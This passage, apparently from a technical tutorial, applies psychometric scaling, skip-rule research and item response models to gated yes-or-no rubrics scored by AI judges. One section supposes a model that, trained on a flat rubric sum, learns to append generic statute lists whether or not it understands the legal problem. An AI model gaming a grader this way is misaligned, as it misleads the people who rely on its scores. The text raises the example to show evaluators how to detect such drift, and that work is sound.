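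Both curves rise, so the pair satisfies Mokken's basic model. His stricter model adds the condition that the curves never cross, which psychometricians call invariant item ordering. A fixed cascade needs something close to this ordering if each gate is to be harder than the one before it for every output. Without it, many poor replies that receive a grade of 0 would have passed the next question.

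Wind describes a simple check that compares the pass rates of each pair of questions within groups of outputs that have similar numbers of "yes" answers to all the other questions. That number is a rough measure of an output's quality. In the deposit data, 85 replies state the duty to justify, and of these 55 give the deadline and 40 explain how to claim. Of the other 15 replies, four give the deadline and two explain how to claim. The deadline is the easier question in both groups, but 15 replies are too few for a firm conclusion. The standard software, an R package called mokken, puts at least 50 cases in each group by default, so a convincing check needs several hundred outputs and more than three questions.

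The order can also depend on who answers the questions. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared a difficulty scale built from AI ratings of comments with one built from human ratings. Two questions changed places. On the AI scale, the question of whether a comment is hate speech ranked lower in difficulty, and the question of whether it dehumanises people ranked higher. The other questions kept their order. A designer who establishes an order with human labels should therefore check it with the judge that will run the cascade, and again after replacing that judge.

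### Why gated data always pass

A test of the question order will always pass if it uses answers collected by running the cascade, with the judge stopping at the first "no" and the designer recording every unasked question as "no". Let xᵢ be the recorded answer to question i, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let j be any later question.

1. A reversal needs xᵢ = 0 and xⱼ = 1.
2. If xᵢ = 0, the judge either answered "no" to question i or had already stopped before reaching it. Either way, it never asked question j.
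3. The coding rule therefore sets xⱼ = 0, and the reversal cannot occur.

So F = 0 for every pair, and H = 1 − 0/E = 1 whenever E > 0, which only requires that some outputs stop by question i and some pass question j. Every recorded pattern is a run of ones followed by zeros, so there are no errors by either count and reproducibility is also 1. This holds regardless of what the questions ask or whether the judge answers them correctly, so even a judge that tossed a coin at each gate would produce a perfect scale.

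In the deposit data, gating leaves only four patterns among the 100 replies, with 30, 25, 30 and 15 replies, and misleadingly raises H from 0.47 to 1. H is also 1 if the cascade is reversed, so that the judge asks first about the claim procedure, then the deadline, then the duty to justify. The recorded pass rates are then 42%, 31% and 30%, so the duty to justify looks like the hardest question, although 85% of the replies state it.

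*On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (2019) gives the same result in a more general form. Any ordered grade can be rewritten as a series of yes-or-no steps, such as "at least 1" and "at least 2", in which a yes never follows a no. So the grades from 0 to 4 in the skills-matching cascade of Veys and colleagues would fit a Guttman scale even if the researchers had chosen the gates badly. We cannot tell from those grades how many of the pairs that failed the domain gate would have passed the activity gate.

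Leaving the unasked answers blank makes H undefined. The judge answers question j only for outputs that passed question i, so every output with both answers has a "yes" to i, and the expected and observed reversals are both zero. A statistical model can fill in the blanks, but only by assuming the relation that the designer wanted to test.

The test therefore needs a sample in which the judge answers every question that makes sense for the output. If a question does not apply, as with the dose in a reply that recommends no drug, the designer excludes that output from the pairs involving that question. Most of the information comes from outputs that fail a gate, and few outputs fail an easy one. If 30 outputs fail a gate and none would have passed the next question, the true share of failures that were wrongly stopped could still be nearly 10% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Adding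 failures to the sample narrows that range, but the designer must then weight the results back to the original proportions before calculating H.

### Skip rules in psychiatric interviews

Psychiatric surveys have had the problem of skipped questions for decades. An interview about major depression typically begins with two core symptoms, depressed mood and loss of interest. People who report neither aren't asked about the other seven criteria, which include poor sleep, fatigue and thoughts of death. This saves time and follows the official definition, which requires at least one core symptom. But researchers who later study how the symptoms relate to each other often record the ones that weren't asked about as absent.

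McBride, van Bezooijen and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Skip-Out Information Loss When Assessing Major Depression Symptoms*, measured how skipping questions affects the data. They used a survey of 8,980 adult twins in Virginia in which interviewers had asked everyone every question. Under the usual skip rule, 63.3% of the twins would have skipped most of the questions. The researchers analysed the nine depression criteria three times: once with all the answers, once with "no" replacing the answers the rule would have skipped, and once without the people who would have skipped.

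| Treatment of people who would have skipped | Average correlation between criteria | Apparent number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their real answers | 0.652 | one |
| Record the skipped answers as "no" | 0.735 | one |
| Leave these people out | 0.320 | two |

Recording blanks as "no" made the symptoms look more closely related than they were. It also gave a table of correlations that no real set of answers could produce, which rules out many standard analyses. McBride and colleagues describe a larger effect in a re-analysis of a US national survey, where the average correlation among four of the later symptoms was 0.94 with blanks recorded as "no" and 0.33 with blanks left out.

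The Virginia data also allow a test of the gate itself. The published counts give a high H for the gate with both fatigue (about 0.72) and thoughts of death (about 0.96). But the skip rule would have lost 329 of the 1,870 reports of fatigue, more than one in six, because those people had neither core symptom. It would have lost only 10 of the 367 reports of thoughts of death. If the interviewers had followed the rule and recorded "no" for the skipped questions, H would have been 1 for both symptoms, and the data could not have shown that the rule loses a larger share of fatigue reports.

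Leaving out the people who skipped distorts the results in a different way, as the fall to 0.320 suggests. Most of the correlation between symptoms comes from the contrast between people who have many and people who have none, and the rule removes most of the second group. A gate that accepts either of two answers also distorts the relationship between those answers. *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score* notes that the skip rule induces a negative association between the two core symptoms. Anyone who got through the gate without depressed mood must have lost interest. Similarly, a rubric gate that accepts either a citation or a worked calculation would make those two merits appear negatively associated among the outputs that pass.

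Researchers can seldom repair such data afterwards. *The Network Structure of Symptoms of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* used a survey in which skip rules had left 49% of the data missing. The study recorded the missing symptoms as absent, which the paper warns may have created strong links within each diagnosis. Only 50 participants, 0.1% of the sample, had said "yes" to every screening question and so answered everything, too few to repeat the analysis with complete data.

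### One pool, several models

Even a sample with every question answered can mislead if it mixes models of different strength. Suppose a strong model and a weak one each write 100 replies, and within each model's replies, the answers to an easy question and a hard one are unrelated.

| | Fail the easy question | Of those, pass the hard question | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 10 of 100 | 8 | 0 |
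| Weak model | 70 of 100 | 7 | 0 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 15 | 0.58 |

The pooled data appear to form a strong scale, but only because one model does better on both questions. If a gate on the easy question stopped a reply from the stronger model, it would be wrong eight times out of ten. Mixing easy and hard tasks also makes the scale look stronger, because both questions are easier to pass when the request is simple.

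The right sample depends on how the scores will be used. For ranking many models, an order that holds across the pool may be enough. If the scores will be used to choose between several replies from one model to one prompt, the order needs to hold within that model, and preferably within that prompt. Wind recommends calculating H separately for each subgroup and comparing the confidence intervals. *Assumptions and properties of two level nonparametric item response theory models* develops versions of Mokken's models for respondents nested in groups, a structure that also fits replies nested in models.

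Training can break an order that a model's replies used to follow. In the earlier example of legal advice, ten of 100 replies missed the area of law, only one of those ten cited the right statute, and H was 0.75. Suppose the developer then trains the model on a flat sum of the two answers, and it learns to end every reply with a list of commonly relevant statutes. Now 80 replies include the right statute, including seven of the ten that still miss the area. If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect eight such replies, so H falls to 0.13.

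The pass rates, 90% and 80%, are still in the old order, so a designer who monitored only those would miss the change. Citing a statute used to be a sign that the model understood the problem, but after training the model cites one whether or not it understands. Anyone who uses a cascade during training therefore needs to have the judge periodically answer all the questions for a fresh sample of outputs.

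Training can also lower H for a harmless reason. As a model improves, its outputs become more alike in quality, losing the contrast between good and bad that kept reversals rare. The share of stopped outputs that would have passed the next question helps distinguish a harmless drop from a harmful one. If that share stays small, the gate is still safe despite the lower H.

### When the judge creates the order

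So far we have assumed that the judge's answers are correct. But its overall impression of a reply may influence every answer, which psychologists call a halo effect. Suppose that 80 of 100 replies really pass an easy question and 50 pass a hard one, and that the two results are unrelated. Ten of the 20 replies that fail the easy question then pass the hard one, as chance predicts, so H is 0. Now suppose that failing the easy question lowers the judge's impression of a reply, and it wrongly answers "no" to the hard question for eight of those ten. Two reversals remain, where chance would give 8.4, so H rises to 0.76.

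Eight mistakes have made two unrelated questions look like a strong scale. If the designer now adds the gate, the judge will never see the hard question for those replies, and the scoring rule will wrongly fail them on it automatically. The designer cannot detect this problem from H or other measures of internal consistency.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend asking each question in a separate request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did this in its main runs, citing research on halo effects in human raters that goes back to 1920. Separate requests keep the judge's answer to one question from influencing its other answers. But the judge still reads the whole reply each time, so confident, fluent prose may create a halo effect that leads it to answer "yes" to every question.

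It is unclear how strong the halo effect is in current AI judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of AI judges that scored student essays, first compared them with human raters who had used a different scoring instrument. The AI judges' halo appeared to be as large as that of trained people or larger. When both used the same instrument, no AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the human raters, and the paper left the question open. Even a halo no larger than that of human raters could inflate H, because people are prone to the same bias.

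A designer can look for it by having people label the same outputs, with a different person answering each question so that no one's overall impression links the answers. If H is 0.3 from those labels and 0.7 from the judge, the judge probably created much of the order in its answers. A cheaper test is to delete the sentence about the deadline from replies that explain how to claim, change nothing else, and ask the judge about the claim procedure again. If its answer often changes to "no", the judge is not treating the questions separately.

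### What researchers have tested so far

No published study appears to have applied Guttman or Mokken analysis to an AI judge's answers to a rubric. The closest work treats AI models as test-takers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used item scalability and two kinds of correlation to find faulty questions in nine benchmarks. A negative value means that models which do well elsewhere tend to fail the question, often because the answer key is wrong. Experts who reviewed the flagged questions found evident flaws in up to 84% of them.

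In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) compared over 100 statistics for the same purpose, including H and counts of Mokken violations. They repeatedly drew 200 questions and 50 test takers from each of three benchmarks. H had an average rank of 35, behind their coefficient at 13, and the violation counts ranked worse than H. Their coefficient measures how much of the variation in answers to one question can be explained by an increasing function of the answers to another. It is signed, so a reversed answer key shows up as a negative value.

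A rubric designer can use the same method to look for faulty questions. If a question has a low or negative H with all the others, it may be ambiguous, or its "yes" and "no" may be reversed, and rewording it may fix the scale. But Hardy and colleagues caution that such statistics do not identify the cause, and that they flag too many questions when a test deliberately measures several things. For example, a sound veto could have a low H only because it has little to do with the other questions.

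Studies of AI judges have mostly used Rasch models, which are logistic models in which every question discriminates equally well. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to AI ratings of summaries. The model subtracts the rater's severity and the difficulty of the dimension being rated, such as coherence, from the summary's quality. Because each dimension's difficulty is the same for every summary, the model assumes that the dimensions have the same order of difficulty for good and bad summaries, and a violation can appear only as poor fit. *Using large language models to evaluate ethical persuasion text* (Barney, Wind and Krishna, 2026) had language models rate speeches and other texts for ethical persuasion. It also used Rasch measurement, not the Mokken methods of Wind's earlier module.

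## Turning the stopping point into a score

When a cascade ends, the designer has to turn the output's stopping point into a number, usually the count of gates passed, as in the deposit example. These counts rank the outputs but are only ordinal, so going from 2 to 3 may be a much bigger improvement than going from 0 to 1.

The differences can be large. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge answer five yes-or-no questions about how well documents served a search query. The judge answered all five for every document because there were no gates. The researchers then estimated each question's difficulty on a shared scale of quality.

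| Question about the document | Difficulty b | Gap from the previous question |
|---|---|---|
| Is its topic related to the query? | −2.57 | |
| Does it contain specific, useful information? | −2.00 | 0.57 |
| Does it discuss the particular thing the query names? | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Does it directly answer the main question? | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Does it treat the topic in depth? | 4.12 | 3.41 |

The last gap is six times the first, yet a simple count adds one point for each.

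Averages are unreliable when the steps between grades are unequal. Suppose half of model A's replies get grade 0 and half get grade 3, while model B's replies are split evenly between grades 1 and 2. Both models average 1.5, but changing the points for a single grade can put either model ahead, even if the order of the grades stays the same. If the top grade is worth 4 points, A leads by 2.0 to 1.5. If instead the bottom grade is worth −1, B leads by 1.5 to 1.0.

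It is safer to compare the share of replies that pass at least one gate, at least two, and all three. If one model's shares are all at least as high as the other's, its average score can't be lower, as long as higher grades get higher numbers. Here the shares are 50%, 50% and 50% for A, and 100%, 50% and 0% for B. Each model is ahead on one share, so the grades alone don't show which is better. The designer has to either decide what each grade is worth to the people who use the replies or use a statistical model to estimate the latent quality θ that each grade indicates.

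### The sequential model

People graded with cascades long before AI judges existed. *On measurement properties of continuation ratio models* (Hemker, van der Ark and Sijtsma, 2001) describes a test of spoken Dutch in which the examinee must ask a colleague for help with a fax machine. An answer with the wrong content scores 0, however good its grammar. If the content is right but the grammar is poor, the answer scores 1. The examiner considers pronunciation only when both are acceptable, to decide between a 2 and a 3.

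The sequential model, which the statistician Gerhard Tutz published in 1990, describes this kind of grading. Each gate has its own curve for the chance of a "yes" from an output that reaches it. In the logistic version, that chance, written pₖ for gate k, follows the two-parameter logistic formula with the gate's own difficulty bₖ. To stop at gate k, an output must pass all the earlier gates and then fail this one:

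P(stop at gate k) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ₋₁ × (1 − pₖ)

For example, an average output (θ = 0) faces three gates with a = 1 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. Its chances of passing each gate it reaches are 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27.

| Gates passed | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.73 × (1 − 0.50) | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.73 × 0.50 × (1 − 0.27) | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.27 | 0.10 |

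Each gate's difficulty applies only to outputs that passed the earlier gates. *A Common Framework for Classical and Tree-Based Item Response Models* (Tutz and Draxler, 2019) illustrates this with the problem (√49 − 9)³. Subtracting 9 from 7 is easier than finding the root, but a pupil who can't find the root never gets to the subtraction. A later gate can therefore legitimately have a lower difficulty than an earlier one.

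De Boeck and Partchev (2012), in *IRTrees*, draw the same model as a tree. At each fork, one branch ends in a grade and the other leads to the next gate. To fit the model, an analyst turns each grade back into answers. With two gates, grade 0 becomes "no, missing", grade 1 becomes "yes, no" and grade 2 becomes "yes, yes". With this approach, standard regression software can estimate each gate's difficulty but not how well the gate discriminates.

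The tree also allows a different latent quality at each gate. In StrongREJECT, for example, whether a model refuses depends on its willingness to help, while the detail in its answer depends largely on what it knows. De Boeck and Partchev point out that grades have no single order when the gates measure different things, because the stopping point determines which quality the grade reflects. An analyst can check for this by comparing how well trees with one θ and with several θs fit the data.

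That comparison needs several cascades for each thing measured, such as the same three gates applied to one model's replies to many prompts. With only one stopping point per output, a good fit is no evidence for the statistical model, because three adjustable difficulties can reproduce any split of outputs among four grades, even if the gates measure unrelated things.

### Why not the better-known models

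Analysts more often use one of two other models for ordered grades. In Samejima's graded response model of 1969, the logistic curve gives the chance, among all outputs, of reaching at least grade k. In Masters's partial credit model of 1982, it gives the chance of grade k among outputs that get either k or the grade just below. The models give different results with the same θ, a and three difficulties as before.

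| Grade | Sequential | Graded response | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The graded response model suits a grader who places the whole output on a scale in a single judgment, such as an AI judge that gives a grade from 0 to 3 in one request. The model involves no steps, and its thresholds must rise from grade to grade. Researchers use it to audit AI judges that grade this way.

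The partial credit model looks more like a cascade, and analysts sometimes read its parameters as the difficulties of steps. Verhelst and Verstralen (2008), in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, show why this is a mistake. Pupils add 1/2 and 0.25, divide the result by 0.03, and then do a third step, which is a square root in one version and a hard integral in the other. Suppose that pupils of a certain ability get these scores:

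| Version | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 10% | 45% | 15% | 30% |
| Integral | 10% | 45% | 45% | almost none |

In both versions, 90% manage the addition and half of those also manage the division, so the sequential model gives the division the same difficulty in both. The partial credit model compares how many score 2 with how many score 1, which is 15 to 45 in the square-root version and 45 to 45 in the other. It therefore rates the same division as 1.1 units harder in the square-root version. If a designer used this model for a cascade, making the last gate easier would make the gate before it look harder.

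The partial credit model is more useful when the judge answers a group of related questions and the designer counts the "yes" answers. Verhelst and Verstralen prove that the model can account for any dependence among the questions in a group, provided the questions discriminate equally, the dependence is equally strong at every θ, and different groups are independent given θ. The designer therefore doesn't have to work out which questions within a group overlap.

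### The quality behind each grade

A designer can use the sequential model to estimate the average quality of the outputs at each grade. Suppose θ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the three gates are as before. Outputs that pass no gates have an average θ of −0.59, and those that pass one, two and three gates average −0.15, 0.32 and 0.96. The average rises by 0.44 between zero and one gates passed and by 0.64 between two and three, even though the gates' difficulties are evenly spaced.

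The value of a grade also depends on the difficulty of the gate that the output failed. If the third gate had a difficulty of 3 instead of 1, the average θ of outputs with grade 2 would rise from 0.32 to 0.51, because many good outputs would fail such a hard gate.

A higher grade can even indicate lower quality. Hemker and colleagues give an example with two equally difficult gates (b = 0), where the first discriminates poorly (a = 1) and the second well (a = 2). Half the outputs have quality θ = 0 and half have θ = 1. Of the outputs that fail the first gate, 35% have θ = 1, compared with only 26% of those that pass it and fail the second. (The article prints 52% for the first figure, but its formula gives 35%.) Failing the second gate is strong evidence of low quality, and passing the first is not enough evidence of high quality to offset it.

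This reversal cannot happen in a single logistic cascade if each gate discriminates no better than the one before it. Opening with a vague question such as "Is the reply helpful?" and following it with a precise one therefore risks a reversal. If people have rated a sample of outputs, the designer can check directly whether the average rating rises with each grade.

Adding up grades from several cascades is riskier. Hemker and colleagues show that no version of the sequential model guarantees that a higher total means higher expected quality. In their example with two tasks, each graded from 0 to 4, a total of 6 can indicate lower expected quality than a total of 5 among strong test takers. They expect such reversals to affect only a few neighbouring totals, so the reversals matter little unless a cutoff falls among those totals.

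### What to do with unasked questions

After a "no" at a gate, a later question that no longer applies doesn't count toward the score, and one whose answer must now be "no" scores zero. Questions that could still be answered either way are harder to score. For example, a reply about deposits that omits the deadline may still explain how to claim, as 11 of 41 did in the earlier sample, but the cascade stops before the judge checks for this.

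The designer can fill in "no" for these skipped questions, drop them from both the points earned and the points available, or estimate θ from only the answers the judge gave. The table shows the results for three gates with the same difficulties and normal distribution as before. Its fourth column shows the result of filling in "no" and then estimating θ as if the judge had given those answers.

| Gates passed | Share of points, skipped counted as "no" | Share of points, skipped dropped | Estimated θ, skipped counted as "no" | Estimated θ, answers given only |
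|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.96 | −0.59 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.32 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Filling in "no" for the later questions treats an output that failed one question as if it had failed three, which makes its estimated quality too low. Even when the later answers are "no" by definition, a designer who gives them no points should leave them out of the quality estimate so that one failure isn't counted more than once.

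Dropping skipped questions keeps the order of grades within one cascade, but it can reverse the order in a larger rubric. Suppose a rubric has five ordinary questions, one gate and four follow-up questions. Reply A satisfies four of the ordinary questions and fails the gate, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. Reply B satisfies the same four, passes the gate and satisfies one follow-up, yet it scores lower, at 6/10, or 0.60.

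*SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping skipped questions in the denominator. Coding agents build 30 business applications from scratch, and the benchmark then runs 5,370 checks linked by 6,167 dependencies. If a check fails, the software skips everything that depends on it, and the skipped checks earn 0 out of their full points. The best agent scored 20.68%. Of the 480 units of functionality the researchers examined from two agents, 63.5% failed because the application never ran stably. Zero is a fair score from a customer's point of view, since nobody can use an application that won't start. But it is weak evidence about the quality of the later code, because most of the checks on that code never ran.

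### When skipping can be ignored

The reason some answers are missing determines whether an analyst can estimate θ from the given answers alone. *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* cites two requirements from the statistician Donald Rubin. First, the answers must be missing at random, meaning that whether an answer is missing depends only on data the analyst has. Second, the process that creates the gaps must share no unknown parameters with the process that creates the answers.

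A cascade with a fixed rule meets both requirements. After a recorded "no" at the second gate, the judge always skips the third, whatever its answer there would have been, so the skip adds no information about quality. The analyst can use the probability of the recorded answers at each θ, which is the product in the sequential model, and ignore the skipped gates.

Simple percentages don't have this protection. In the deposit sample, 42% of all replies explain how to claim, but a judge running the cascade checks this only for the 55 replies that pass the first two gates, and 30 of those (55%) pass. The estimate of θ also depends on accurate difficulties and on all the questions reflecting the same quality. If the questions reflect different qualities, answers at the early gates poorly predict the answers to skipped questions.

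Gaps that arise in other ways may not be ignorable. Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, examined whether missing answers can be ignored when they result from adaptive testing, time limits, omissions or people choosing their tasks. Omitted answers usually can't be ignored, since people tend to skip questions they find hard. An AI judge can leave similar gaps if it answers "cannot tell" mostly for muddled outputs, or if its requests time out on long ones. When the judge's service fails, *SaaSBench* excludes any check that needs the judge from both the points earned and the points available. This is fair only if the failures affect good and bad applications equally.

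### Stopping rules in ability tests

Intelligence tests given one-on-one have long had the same scoring problem. The examiner asks questions from easiest to hardest, stops after a set number of errors, and usually counts the remaining questions as wrong. In the current Wechsler scale for children, one subtest stops after two errors in a row and another after three. A cascade is stricter because it stops after the first error.

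*Treatment of Not-Administered Items on Individually Administered Intelligence Tests* (He and Wolfe, 2012) simulated tests of this kind, varying the stopping rule, test length, method of estimating ability and treatment of unasked questions. The ability estimates were least accurate when unasked questions counted as wrong, and more accurate when they were treated as never presented or as partly correct.

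Bayesian estimates, which take into account how ability is distributed in the population, also tended to have smaller errors than maximum likelihood estimates, which use only the answers and can be extreme when there are few of them. If an output fails the first gate of a cascade, its only answer is a "no", which becomes more probable the lower θ is. The maximum likelihood estimate of its quality is therefore minus infinity, while the Bayesian estimate in the table above is −0.59. He and Wolfe call the missing answers nonignorable, but by Rubin's definition they are ignorable when the stopping rule depends only on recorded answers. He and Wolfe's results also favour leaving the missing answers out over counting them as wrong.

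Wolfe and Linacre (2000), in *How Much Bias in answer till 3 wrong?*, simulated a test that began with questions well below the examinee's ability and stopped after three errors in a row. The average bias was negligible, but some individual estimates were far off. They warn against using this stopping rule when questions are close together in difficulty.

Closely spaced gates are a problem in a cascade too. With a = 1, an average output has a 61% chance of passing three gates with difficulties of −3, −2 and −1. With 12 gates, spaced a quarter of a unit apart from −3 to −0.25, the chance of passing them all is 6%. The chance falls because each added gate can stop the output by accident, even though every gate's difficulty is below the output's level.

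In *Setting Discontinue Rules for Progressive Tests*, Chen, Brinchmann and Braeken (2025) measured the effect using real answers from 209 six-year-olds in Norway, who had taken a vocabulary test with 12 blocks of 12 questions. The test normally stops after a block with eight or more errors. The researchers applied stricter rules to the recorded answers and compared the results.

| Errors in a block that stop the test | Median questions asked | Mean score | Rank correlation with the normal rule |
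|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (normal rule) | 108 | 73 | |
| 7 | 84 | 69 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 72 | 62 | 0.76 |

Stopping one error earlier left 60% of the scores unchanged, but one child lost as many as 30 points. If a school used the test to find children who needed extra help, the five-error rule would produce 24% false positives. These comparisons may understate the losses, because the normal rule had already cut most of the tests short.

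A rubric designer can compare stopping rules the same way, as with the deposit questions. The best rule may differ between groups. To keep false positives below 10%, the vocabulary test could stop after six errors for four-year-olds but needed seven for six-year-olds.

There is no agreed standard for how much change in scores is acceptable. The Wechsler manual required a rank correlation of at least 0.98 between scores before and after applying the rule, changes to fewer than 5% of scores, and an average difference of no more than 2 points. Chen, Brinchmann and Braeken note that the manual does not explain why these limits are adequate.

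### Calibrating scores with rubric answers

Five gates allow only six grades, so many outputs tie. Schmidt and colleagues found that five yes-or-no answers could not rank search results finely enough even without gates. So they also had the judge compare documents in groups of ten, and combined the comparisons into a score t for each document.

These comparison scores rank the documents for one query but mean little across queries, because the best document for one query may be worse than the tenth best for another. The researchers used the five rubric questions to put all the queries on one scale. They modeled each document's quality as θ = τt + α and used the two-parameter logistic model for the chance of a "yes" to each question.

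Each query has its own τ and α, which stretch and shift its comparison scores to match the judge's rubric answers. Each question's discrimination and difficulty are the same for every query. A document's final score is the average chance of a "yes" across the five questions, weighted by their discriminations.

One quality, θ, explained most of the relationship between the answers. The average correlation between the answers to two questions fell from 0.60 to 0.12 once the model accounted for θ. Predicted pass rates differed from the judge's actual rates by an average of 0.017, compared with 0.371 when the researchers used the raw comparison scores. These results show only that the model describes the judge well.

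The comparison with human grades is better evidence of validity. Forty-six annotators graded 2,268 documents without seeing the scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795 after calibration. The calibrated score ranked a document that the annotators found useful above one that they did not 91.0% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for the benchmark's existing labels was 65.1%, partly because many documents had the same label.

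The study doesn't show how well a cascade would have done, since the judge answered every question and the comparisons required further requests. But when the researchers left one dataset out of the estimation, the question parameters still predicted that dataset's answers much better than average pass rates did. A designer might therefore estimate the difficulties once, from a fully answered sample, and use them to score later gated outputs, as long as the judge and the kind of output stay the same.

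## Ordering the questions and deciding when to stop

In the deposit example, the judge asked its three questions from easiest to hardest, but it could have started with the hardest. Of the 100 replies, 42 explain how to claim, 31 of those give the deadline, and 30 of those state the landlord's duty. If the judge stops at the first "no", this reverse order takes 100 + 42 + 31 = 173 questions, compared with 240 for the original order. Both orders find the same 30 replies that pass everything. But in the reverse order, 58 replies get a grade of 0, including 25 that lack only the claim procedure.

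So the reverse order is better for deciding which replies can go out without a human check, but worse for grading them. The best first question depends on what the designer wants to use the answers for.

| Aim | Question to ask first |
|---|---|
| Grades that rise with quality | the easiest |
| The cheapest decision to accept or reject | the one with the lowest cost per chance of a "no" |
| The fewest questions on a reliable cumulative scale | the one that splits the outputs in half |
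| The most precise estimate of latent quality | the most informative one at the current estimate |

Whatever the aim, a logical prerequisite has to come before the question that depends on it.

### The cheapest order for accepting or rejecting

Suppose an output must pass three unrelated gates with pass rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each gate takes one request to the judge, and judging stops at the first failure. Running the gates from hardest to easiest takes 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.85 requests per output on average, while running them from easiest to hardest takes 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 2.53.

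If the gates differ in cost, the cheapest order sorts them by cost divided by the chance of failure, c / (1 − p), with the lowest ratio first. To see why, take two neighbouring gates, A and B. With A first, the pair costs c_A + p_A c_B for each output that reaches it, and with B first it costs c_B + p_B c_A. Putting A first is cheaper when

c_A / (1 − p_A) < c_B / (1 − p_B)

The swap doesn't affect any other gate, because the same outputs get through the pair either way. A designer can keep swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and each swap lowers the cost until the gates are sorted. For example, a word count in ordinary software might cost a thousandth of a judge request and reject 2% of outputs, which gives a ratio of cost to rejection rate of 0.05. A judge question that rejects half the outputs has a ratio of 2, so the word count should come first even though it rarely rejects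 anything.

Prerequisites complicate the sorting. Suppose a reply must cite a source (90% do), the source must support the claim (20% of cited sources do), and the reply must stay under 300 words (60% do, regardless of their sources). The citation gate has the highest ratio, 10, but it must come before the support gate, which is the strictest. Together, the two source gates take an average of 1.9 requests and reject 82% of replies, for a ratio of 2.3. The length gate has a ratio of 2.5, so the source gates should go first. That order takes 2.08 requests on average, compared with 2.14 when the length gate goes first.

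When the answers to different questions are related, the relevant pass rate for a gate is the rate among outputs that reach it. In the deposit data, 15% of all replies omit the landlord's duty. But if the judge asks about that duty last, the question takes 31 requests and leads to only one rejection. On a perfect cumulative scale, the answer to the hardest question is enough to accept or reject an output.

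The cost rule applies only if every "no" has the same consequence. A veto question that one output in a thousand fails has a ratio of 1,000, so it goes last under the rule. That order works when any failure means rejection. But if an output that fails an earlier gate keeps partial credit, the judge still has to ask the veto question, or a dangerous output could keep that credit.

### Halving a cumulative scale

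A perfect cumulative scale with seven gates has eight possible grades, from 0 to 7, and a judge can find the right one in three questions. The judge starts with the fourth gate. A "yes" means the grade is at least 4, so the judge moves to the sixth gate; after a "no" it moves to the second. Each answer halves the number of possible grades, from eight to four, then two, then one. If all eight grades are equally common, an easiest-first cascade takes 4.4 questions on average.

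The cascade can still need fewer requests if most outputs fail early. In the vacancy-matching cascade of Veys and colleagues, more than 99% of pairs stopped at one of the first two gates. A halving search that started with the second gate would need two requests for each of those pairs, while the cascade needs one for a pair that fails the first gate. The best opening question splits the outputs evenly, and it may be far from the middle of the list.

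Halving also works on the imperfect deposit scale. The judge first checks each reply for the deadline. If the reply states it, the judge checks for the claim procedure next, and otherwise for the duty. This takes 200 questions for the 100 replies, 40 fewer than the cascade. The same 15 replies as before get the wrong score, but now 11 score too low and four too high. The judge credits those four with stating the duty without checking whether they do.

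### Choosing the most informative question

An adaptive test replaces the fixed scale with an estimate of latent quality, θ, and updates it after every answer. It requires a difficulty b and discrimination a for each question, which the designer estimates beforehand from fully answered outputs. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Start with a provisional estimate of θ, usually the average, 0.
2. Ask the unasked question that is most informative at that estimate.
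3. Update the estimate using all the answers so far.
4. Stop once the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

In the two-parameter logistic model, the information from a question at quality θ is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the chance of a "yes". *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that choosing the largest value favours questions that discriminate well and are close in difficulty to the current estimate. The product P(1 − P) is largest when P = 0.5, and near zero when the answer is almost certain in advance. Doubling a question's discrimination quadruples its information when P = 0.5.

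If the answers are independent given θ, the total information is the sum of the information from each question, and the standard error of the estimate is approximately 1 / √(ΣI). Take five questions with a = 1.5 and an output with θ = 0. If all five have difficulty 0, each contributes 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.5625, so the total is 2.81 and the standard error is 1 / √2.81 = 0.60. If their difficulties are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the total is 1.44 and the standard error is 0.83.

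| Difficulties of the five questions | Standard error at θ = 0 | Standard error at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| All 2 | 1.40 | 0.60 |

The fixed set that is best for an average output is the worse of the first two for a very good output. An adaptive test is meant to get close to 0.60 for both outputs by using a rough estimate of each output's quality to select questions of about that difficulty.

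### What one wrong answer does

Suppose seven gates have difficulties from −3 to 3, one unit apart, and each has a = 1.5. An output with θ = 2.5 should pass the first six, but the judge wrongly answers "no" to the fourth, which has difficulty 0. All its later answers are correct. For the adaptive estimate, assume θ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Question | Halving search | Adaptive estimate |
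|---|---|---|
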